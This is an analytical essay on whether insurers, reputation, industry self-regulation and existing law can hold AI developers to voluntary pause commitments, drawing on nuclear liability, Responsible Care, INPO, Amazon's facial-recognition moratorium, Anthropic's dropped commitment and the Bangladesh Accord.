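People who want insurers to regulate AI often cite nuclear power. In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers would jointly offer only $60 million of cover for each one. Utilities and equipment makers were unwilling to risk bankruptcy from damages above that amount. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore capped the total liability for an accident at $560 million, of which the government promised to pay $500 million.

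Reactor operators now fund the cover themselves. Each one buys $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must pay up to about $158 million for each reactor it owns. Across about 95 reactors, these payments could total about $15 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider further help for victims.

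Reddy, who writes a Substack newsletter, argues that private insurance gives each operator a reason to be careful, while the shared layer of coverage encourages the industry to coordinate. An operator with four reactors could owe more than $600 million for an accident at another company's plant, so it has good reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

The cap weakens both incentives. No insurer or operator has to set aside money for losses above it, so premiums don't reflect those losses. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion. The estimate for compensation and decontamination alone was several times the American limit.

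Insurers also deserve only part of the credit for the safety of American reactors. A federal regulator can shut a plant down, and the operators inspect each other through a peer body whose ratings affect some of their premiums.

### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Most American businesses buy general liability insurance, which pays if their work injures somebody or damages property. Insurers wrote many of these policies before generative AI became common, and the policies neither include nor exclude it. The industry calls this silent cover, and it means the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced.

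Many insurers are now preparing to exclude the risk. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for the American market, issued three optional exclusions effective January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. The forms' definition of generative AI, quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, would include almost any chatbot or coding assistant. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insured company might lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved.

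CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and, citing The Information, that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an insurance marketplace counted 4,078 state-level exclusion records up to the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force.

These figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover, because an insurer with permission to use an exclusion may leave it out. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its own. A Verisk executive told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. Insurers also have a commercial reason to hesitate,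 since a client who uses AI everywhere may buy from a competitor with a narrower exclusion. Brokers also dislike broad exclusions. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

A blanket exclusion is a poor way to encourage caution. A careful company and a reckless one lose the same cover, so neither has a new reason to change how it uses AI. Some companies may stop using it, which would reduce sales for every developer, whether or not it had kept its promises. CSIS expects exclusions to slow adoption and gives good reasons, but it doesn't measure any slowdown.

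### Specialist cover and its standards

A few insurers do sell cover for AI. Munich Re agrees with a client on how accurate an AI system should be, and pays if it performs worse. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for problems such as false outputs and breaches of regulations. AIUC sells up to $50 million, and clients can have their products tested against AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. Beazley's underwriters ask clients how they govern their AI before offering cover.

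The market for AI insurance has no standard product yet. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and found that specialist cover was splitting by type of harm.

These standards mostly concern how a finished product behaves. An insurer might check that an AI customer service agent doesn't invent refunds or leak records, and charge less if it passes. The lower premium gives a company a reason to fix the agent, and perhaps to postpone its launch, but it gives a developer no reason to delay training its next model.

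### What the leading developers can buy

The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance for the lawsuits they already face. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, an October 2025 Financial Times report, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that helped OpenAI, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide models.

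Kalinich worried most that a single mistake by a developer could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. An insurer that covers 10,000 shops against fire can count on most of them not burning down in the same year. But if all 10,000 rely on the same model and it fails, they may all claim in the same week.

Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Anthropic also said that even the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company had already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover, as Sellers (2026) reports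 in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Both companies have reportedly considered using a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but it does little to restrain its owner, because the developer would set its own premium and decide whether to refuse itself cover.

### The case for insurers as regulators

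Trout argues that insurers are most useful against catastrophic harm to people who are not customers, because market pressure does little to prevent it. An insurer could charge a developer for that risk before any accident.

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares insurers with private auditors. A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, but an insurer risks its own money if it is too lenient. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear scheme.

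CSIS objects that the nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors in known places, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. This is a serious problem for insuring everyday use of AI, but it matters less for a pause, because only a few developers train the most powerful models, in large data centres. An insurer that covered only catastrophes from those models would have few clients to inspect.

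Trout proposes, roughly, that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised mutual (an insurer owned by its clients), and forbid them to rely on pure captives. A single insurer would avoid the competition that made cyber insurers undemanding. If five developers each pledged $10 billion to cover a disaster caused by any of them, each could lose that money through another's conduct and would have a good reason to support inspections of all five. The mutual could also impose the same conditions on each of them, so a developer that paused would not fall behind the others.

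Trout doesn't expect developers to set this up by themselves, so this version of regulation by insurance needs a new law. Legislators would have to decide who must insure and for how much, but could leave most of the safety conditions to the insurer. Without a law, a developer could leave as soon as the mutual demanded a pause.

### No loss history and impossible losses

Insurers have little information for pricing an AI catastrophe. Reddy points out that nuclear reactor designs were fairly stable and earlier accidents gave insurers some data, whereas AI models change quickly and have no record of catastrophes. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright, including the requirement that insurers know roughly as much about the risk as their clients do. Developers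 also restrict access to some of their most capable models, which makes those models even harder for outsiders to judge.

An insurer can reward caution without knowing the exact probability of a disaster. It only has to recognise which precautions reduce the risk and charge less to developers that take them. It could start with things it can check, such as who has access to the model weights or whether outside evaluators may see the training plans. But it would struggle, as Anthropic and METR did, to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold for a pause.

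The size of the possible losses is a harder objection to answer. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and could halve that chance by delaying its models at a cost of $300 million a year. If its insurer covers only the first $300 million of harm, the insurer's expected payout is $3 million a year. Halving the risk saves the insurer $1.5 million, so that is the largest discount it can offer. It would have to cover $60 billion of harm, or 200 times as much, before the discount paid for the delay. (Apart from the $300 million of cover, which matches the highest figure reported for OpenAI, these numbers are invented.)

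Other investors might supply some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They would presumably demand higher interest from developers they considered reckless. But bonds and insurance can't be priced properly for a disaster that would kill most people or destroy the financial system, because the insurer can't lose more than it has and there may be nobody left to collect.

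Stricter liability law might not solve this. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that making companies pay even when they were not careless could hurt the people the rule is meant to protect, if their cost of insuring against injury rises by more than the extra safety is worth.

Rich developers may also go without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times the highest estimate of OpenAI's insurance cover. A company with that much money has a lot to lose in court, so it has some reason to be careful even without an insurer. But the money isn't set aside for victims. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and could spend much of its cash before an accident happens.

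### When insurers have stopped an activity

Losing insurance can stop a client that has no other way to pay claims. In 2010 Maywood, a small city in California, disbanded its police force after losing its liability insurance, largely over claims against the police. The county sheriff took over policing the city.

Larger examples usually involve a government. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require such insurance, so most tankers stopped carrying it and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. A refusal of cover can be this powerful when clients can't operate without it, but here insurers were carrying out the governments' decision. Insurers also withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. That helped to stop traffic, though missiles and mines had already given shipowners good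 reason to stay away.

When a lack of insurance has threatened something a government wanted, the government has often provided the cover itself, as with the Price-Anderson Act. In 1976 American drug companies held back a swine flu vaccine because insurers would not cover it, and that August Congress made the federal government responsible for claims. Britain set up a state-backed insurance pool in 1993 after IRA bombings drove insurers away from terrorism risks in London, and the United States did something similar after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

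The same could easily happen with AI. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, partly so that American companies will adopt AI faster. A backstop without safety conditions would remove the little restraint that insurers now provide. China told its insurers in March 2026 to support AI and other priority technologies, and its largest property insurer is under state control. Western insurers would therefore be unlikely to slow Chinese developers by refusing coverage.

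Losing insurance cover is unlikely to make a leading developer pause at present. The developer doesn't need liability insurance to start a training run, and it already operates with far less cover than it might owe. Most policies also last a year, so an insurer that declined to renew could act months too late. A clause that suspended cover as soon as the developer broke its pause commitment would work faster, but few developers would change their plans to keep $300 million of cover.

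Insurers may have more influence over the people who run the company. Directors' and officers' insurance pays the costs when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders, and Sellers reports that Anthropic expects to pay more for it. An insurer could exclude claims that arise from a broken pause commitment, which would give each director a personal reason to ask whether the conditions had been met. But Baker and Griffith (2007), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, interviewed people in the business and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies whose directors they covered. A rich developer could also promise to pay many of its directors' costs itself, but that promise would be worth least after a disaster that bankrupted the company.

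## Reputation, alone and shared across an industry

An insurer loses money when its client causes harm. Most people with an opinion about an AI company have no such stake, and many will never act on their opinion.

A company's reputation is what other people believe about how it will behave in future. A bad reputation harms the company only when people act on that belief. A developer that a million people consider reckless loses nothing until some of them cancel their subscriptions, turn down its job offers or vote for politicians who want to regulate it.

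Reputation does little by itself, but it brings a breach to the attention of people who can punish the company in other ways, including some whom the breach never affected. For example, a bank that doesn't care about pauses might still hesitate to trust its records to a company that has just broken a well-known promise.

### When a whole industry gets the blame

Outsiders often can't tell the companies in an industry apart, so a scandal at one hurts the rest. Each company then wants the others to behave well, but would also like to leave the expensive precautions to them.

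Suppose, using invented figures, that a precaution would cost a chemical company $30 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a disaster at its plants by 5 percentage points. A disaster would cost $4 billion in lost business, so the precaution saves an average of $200 million a year. If the public blames only the company responsible, that company gets the whole saving and pays for the precaution. If the public blames every company in proportion to its sales, a company with 5% of the market saves itself only $10 million, so it skips the precaution and hopes the others are more careful. A company with 25% of the market saves itself $50 million, so it takes the precaution even if nobody else does.

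The leading AI developers have a milder version of this problem because there are so few of them. In this example, five developers of equal size would each save $40 million, so each would take the precaution. The leading developers seem to share a reputation to some extent. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about a serious incident "involving any frontier AI", even one that its own models did not cause. But a long pause would cost a developer far more than $30 million a year.

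### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how this and other accidents damaged the reputation of the American chemical industry. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Apart from people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies.

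In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but each decided by how much, and a company could have met the rule by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly assessment of their own company's progress, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

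Many members did not keep even promises that were easy to check. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 of their facilities to ask nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% of the facilities responded and only 17% of those answered every question.

King and Lenox measured whether members polluted less. They took the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996 and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

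Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as the example about market share would suggest. Companies that polluted more than others of their kind were also more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care worked as a smoke screen, because a dirty company could point to its membership when critics complained. When they compared each company only with itself, before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left after 1990, so this comparison had little chance of detecting a difference.

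Companies that were struggling to reduce their pollution may have joined to get help, which could explain why members improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking at each company's other plants. If local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too. The New Jersey politicians have no other influence on the Louisiana plant, so a change in its pollution is more likely to come from membership.

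They used this method to study 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution relative to similar plants outside the programme. Their main estimate was compatible with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher, which exceeds the average yearly improvement of 6%. That result was only marginally significant, but in the final version of the study, which covered 3,278 plants, the estimated increase in pollution intensity was about 15%.

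Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents, the problem that prompted it. The same two economists estimated that from 1988 to 2001 membership prevented 0.7 to 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. An explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and gets into the newspapers, so managers have good reasons to prevent one whatever their trade association does. A steady release of toxic gas does the company little harm, and most people never look it up.

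A broken pause commitment is more like the steady release. The developer gains from it, and outsiders may not find out for months.

### What outside certification added

The association approved outside certification in June 2002 and required it of members from 2005. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* now advertises these audits with the words "Don't just take our word for it".

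Third-party certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. A 2014 working paper by Li, Khanna and Vidovic cited an early draft of the emissions study as evidence that members' pollution fell after certification, but the published version did not find this.

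One likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices. A company can have an excellent procedure for reviewing its waste every year and still produce a lot of it. An audit confirming that an AI developer had followed its own safety policy would have the same problem if the policy let the developer go ahead whatever the tests showed.

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first studied the programme, later took a more favourable view. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the association had responded constructively to their criticism and that its reforms seemed to be working. But the study he cited appeared in 2005, too early to provide much evidence about compulsory certification. He also reported that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about their industry.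 If so, the industry's reputation improved even though its members were cutting pollution no faster than anyone else. For an industry with a bad name, changing what people think of its companies is often cheaper than changing what the companies do.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators went much further after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which a presidential panel had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

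INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant about every two years, then grades it. It keeps the grades from the public, but its president shows them to the chief executives of all the operators at a yearly meeting. An executive with a bad grade has to face peers who know that an accident at his plant could lead the government to close theirs. They would also have to help pay for the damage under the nuclear liability scheme. Devanney, who writes a newsletter about nuclear power, credits this shared liability for INPO's success, and adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

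Shame in front of one's peers can be a severe penalty. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO's president wrote to the owner that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. By then, however, the owner needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant, so its board was under pressure from the regulator as well as from other utilities.

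American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO's leaders told a presidential commission in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. It is hard to say how much self-regulation contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators lose money whenever a reactor stops. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also note that in small industries nearly every company adopts such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare with the members.

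INPO's success also depended partly on the regulator. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote a description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needed to involve the NRC, because operators knew that it might do so if they ignored an inspector's advice.

But a regulator alone was not enough, since the NRC already existed in 1979 and did not prevent the accident. Chemical companies had regulators too, but in its first decade Responsible Care had no procedure for referring failing members to them. INPO had the advantage of inspectors who knew what to look for and could refer the worst cases to someone with the power to act.

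INPO is poor evidence against the common view that restraint needs a threat of legislation. The operators set it up when a presidential panel was examining them and many people wanted reactor construction stopped, and it has always worked alongside a government body that can close a plant. When officials considered a similar organisation for the oil industry after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the co-chairman of the presidential commission said it would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

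AI developers could still copy much of INPO's design. Inspectors with experience of training large models could visit each company and present their grades to all the chief executives together. The accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 already includes independent audits. But nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so a utility that closed a plant for repairs did not lose customers to its neighbors. A bad grade might well embarrass an AI executive, but his rivals would gain customers if he paused. The United States also has no regulator yet to which the inspectors could refer a company that ignored them.

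### Amazon's moratorium on police facial recognition

Amazon's restraint on facial recognition is a better test of whether a legislative threat is necessary, because the company expected a law that never came. On 10 June 2020, about two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software. Civil liberties groups had campaigned for two years against selling it to police, and researchers had found that it made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Amazon said Congress seemed ready to act, and a year might give lawmakers enough time to pass suitable rules.

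IBM had left the market two days before Amazon's announcement. The day after it, Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. Each withdrawal made the companies still selling more conspicuous.

Congress passed no such law, but Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021. Legislation was still possible then, because the House of Representatives had just passed a policing bill that restricted facial recognition, and several cities and states had adopted their own rules. Talks in the Senate collapsed that September, and the moratorium outlasted them by years, which suggests that the prospect of legislation was not the only thing holding it in place. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium, which it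 said covered police departments' use of the software's face comparison feature in criminal investigations.

So a company can keep up a restraint after the law it was waiting for fails to appear. Amazon's case is also unusual because it was asking for a law, whereas companies usually hold back to avoid one. Reputation is the most plausible reason Amazon continued its restraint. Resuming sales would have revived the old criticism and brought in very little money, since only a few police forces were known to use the software and Amazon's cloud business had sales of about $45 billion in 2020.

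The restraint was also narrow, as the FBI project showed, and outsiders could not easily check how Amazon applied it. It did not stop police from using facial recognition, because Clearview AI and other specialist companies kept selling it. Those companies had no retail shoppers who might object, and police were among their main customers.

The extension also helped by removing the moratorium's end date. Amazon could then keep the moratorium going by doing nothing, and anyone inside the company who wanted to resume sales had to argue for it. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, by contrast, ends in January unless somebody decides to prolong it.

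### The reaction to Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment should show how much a developer's own reputation restrains it. Few companies had relied so heavily on a reputation for caution, and the change was public.

On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares started trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had organised. They wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but "races to build it first", and that it uses its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public. They concluded that it is "not a safe AI company". In its own announcement, the Center for AI Safety cited Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause and its lobbying on AI safety bills, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

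The statement's signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. About 430 people had signed by the evening of the share offering (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 by 24 November. The statement's claim that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its safety pledges was a little unfair, because Anthropic had published the new policy and explained at length why it was giving up the old one.

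The offering went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who work for the organisation behind the statement, note in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that it was the largest offering ever.

### Did reputation fail?

The simplest reading is that it did, since Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise and nine months later investors gave it more money than any company had ever raised in this way. It did not win them over by promising restraint. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research.

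The share offering is a poor measure of reputational cost, however. Investors had known about the policy change since February, so they learned little from the statement. Some may have paid more because of the change, since a company that might stop work for an unknown period is a riskier investment. Before the offering, Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that analysts might consider Anthropic "slow and too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful model first. A reputation for caution can therefore lose a company money with some audiences even if it earns money with others.

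Breaking a promise hurts a company's reputation only to the extent that people believed the promise. If people had thought there was a 90% chance that Anthropic would pause when its conditions were met, and now think the chance is 10%, some of them might act on that change. But if their original estimate was 20%, they have much less to revise. Williams and Freund, for example, had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

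The timing may also have protected Anthropic's reputation. Within days of dropping the commitment, it refused the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and many ChatGPT users switched to Claude. Someone who heard about both decisions that week could easily have thought better of the company.

Some evidence also suggests that reputation still restrains Anthropic. The company warns in its filing that developing models faster than it can protect them could cause "reputational harm", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points out that the filing even lists Amodei's reputation as a risk. This shouldn't count for much, because lawyers put almost every conceivable danger into such documents. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* is somewhat better evidence because it gives the judgement of outside analysts. It describes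 safety as central to the company's brand and warns that a failure could damage the trust of its business customers.

Anthropic's conduct fits this. It kept publishing risk reports after it dropped the commitment, and it announced its six-week delay eleven days after the offering. A company that thought nobody cared about its reputation for safety would have had less reason to do either. But Congress was about to change hands when Anthropic announced the delay, so the decision can't be attributed to reputation alone.

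These observations are consistent if reputation restrains Anthropic in some ways and not in others. Like a chemical company, it has strong reasons to avoid a visible accident, and those reasons can justify a delay of a few weeks. But a pause long enough to let competitors overtake it would harm Anthropic far more than its critics have so far.

### Why critics target the company that promised

The signatories acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This is reasonable, since people who took a job or bought shares because of that image have a right to complain if it is false. But a rival that never promised to pause can't be accused of breaking that promise, and its managers might conclude from the statement that it is safer not to make one.

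Critics should still criticize companies that break promises. If companies could break them without consequence, nobody would have reason to believe the next one. Critics can avoid discouraging promises by holding every developer to the same standard, whether or not it has made any.

The MisAnthropic signatories also put less pressure on Anthropic than they could have. In their statement, they urged readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but did not ask anyone to cancel a contract, sell shares or turn down a job. They would have struggled to agree on a demand, because some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

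A smaller group that agreed on its aims could do more by announcing in advance what its members would do and when, much as employees could by promising to refuse work. The developer would then know roughly what consequences a breach would bring before deciding whether to commit one, and the group would not have to organise a response after training had begun.

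## How existing law supports or undermines private restraint

Voluntary restraint can last without a threat of new legislation and still depend on existing law. If an AI developer signs a contract that obliges it to pause, a court can enforce that promise even if legislators have never considered pauses. Such a case would count against the common view that restraint depends on the threat of legislation, because the developer chose what to promise and the state only enforced it.

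Existing law can also undermine voluntary restraint. Competitors that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law, and officials can use their purchasing powers to punish a company for what it refuses to do.

### Promises that somebody can sue over

Outsiders generally can't sue Anthropic for breach of contract when it drops a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, because nobody gave the company anything in exchange for the commitment. To make a promise enforceable, a company has to make it to a specific party with a reason to sue.

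In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Many clothing brands already had codes of conduct for their suppliers, but workers had no way to enforce them. In May, brands and retailers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. About 200 companies eventually joined, including H&M, Adidas and Primark, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*.

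Under the accord, independent engineers inspected the factories. Each brand had to make its suppliers fix the hazards, ensure that the suppliers could afford the repairs, and stop buying from any that refused. If a brand failed to do this, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides the dispute and national courts can enforce its decision.

The unions used this power against two brands in 2016, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records. They argued that the brands had not made factories repair hazards in time or ensured that the factories had the money to do so. The brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. The terms of the first settlement are confidential. In the second, IndustriALL announced, the brand agreed to pay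 $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for workers.

That is about $13,000 a factory, which a global brand could easily afford. The tribunal also kept the brands' names secret, so shoppers couldn't punish them. Still, the unions got money out of companies that had been slow to pay, and every other signatory learned that the unions were willing to bring a claim.

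The accord had less protection against the government of Bangladesh. Factory owners and officials came to resent foreign inspectors, and in 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered the accord's local office to close. After long negotiations, a new body that included the factory owners took over the inspections in 2020. The brands were still bound by their promises to the unions, but the engineers needed permission to work in the country.

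An AI developer could sign a similar contract with two research nonprofits, giving each the right to demand arbitration if the developer trained a model when its own conditions required a pause. Compensation would be a poor remedy, because the nonprofits would lose no money from the breach, and American courts usually refuse to enforce an agreed payment that is far larger than any plausible loss. A better contract would let the arbitrator order the developer to stop training.

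Speed would matter too. The Bangladesh claims took more than a year, long enough for an AI developer to gain and use a lead. But commercial arbitration has faster procedures. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, for example, an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file.

The parties to a contract can always agree to cancel it, so the developer would need to choose partners it couldn't easily persuade to cancel. A nonprofit that depends on the developer for money or access to its models would be a bad choice.

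### What a company charter can bind

A company can also bind itself through its charter, the document that sets out who elects the directors and what the directors need permission to do. A charter is harder to change than a safety policy because shareholders usually have to vote on the change.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. This duty helps directors who want to pause, since a shareholder would struggle to sue them for giving up profit. It puts very little pressure on directors who don't want to pause, because only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, and courts leave directors a lot of discretion.

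Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees, who may not directly hold the company's stock, elect a majority of the board. According to Fortune's account of the October 2026 share filing, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

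This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases, because they can't outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. But it doesn't stop the founders and directors from abandoning a pause commitment themselves. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its commitment in February 2026. Trustees who disapproved could have tried to replace directors over time, but the policy required the board only to consult them.

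The trust's power has no end date, but shareholders may be able to change it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case the untested design worked badly. Fortune reports that the trust's power can still be amended. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, they could block any attempt to weaken the trust, and they would need less support from other stockholders to weaken it themselves.

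Anthropic could put the pause in its charter. A clause might forbid the company to start a training run above a stated size unless the trustees agreed that its safety conditions had been met, and require a separate vote of the trustees to remove the clause. Delaware law lets a charter give one class of shares a veto of this kind, and the trust already holds its own class. But a badly chosen threshold would also be hard to correct.

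Charity law has led OpenAI to accept a check on its releases. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged its restructuring in 2025. To satisfy them, it agreed that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee has no duty to use this power, and the agreement concerns releases more than training. But because OpenAI made this commitment to the attorneys general, it can't withdraw it just by changing a policy on its website.

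### False statements about safety

A developer that secretly broke its pause commitment could face lawsuits that it would avoid by abandoning the commitment openly. American securities law lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue, without proving intent to deceive, if the offering documents contained a false statement that a reasonable investor would have considered important. For most later statements, investors must prove that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

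In 2010, for example, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Shareholders sued, alleging that Massey had misled them about its safety record, and the company that had since bought Massey settled for $265 million.

Vague statements carry much less legal risk than specific ones. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its ethics code, and shareholders argued that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because a code of ethics expresses aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could probably say that it "takes safety seriously" without much risk, but it would take a large risk if it falsely said that it had trained no model above a certain size since November.

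A company's promise about the future is fraudulent only if the company didn't intend to keep the promise when making it. Anthropic openly dropped its promise before it sold shares to the public, so investors would have trouble showing that the promise deceived them.

The penalty for lying could be severe. Investors paid about $81 billion for shares in Anthropic's offering. If a falsehood in the offering documents came to light and the price fell to 10% below what they had paid, they would lose about $8 billion. But investors can recover damages only if they lose money. If investors welcomed the news that a developer had kept training through a supposed pause, the share price would rise and shareholders would have no loss to claim.

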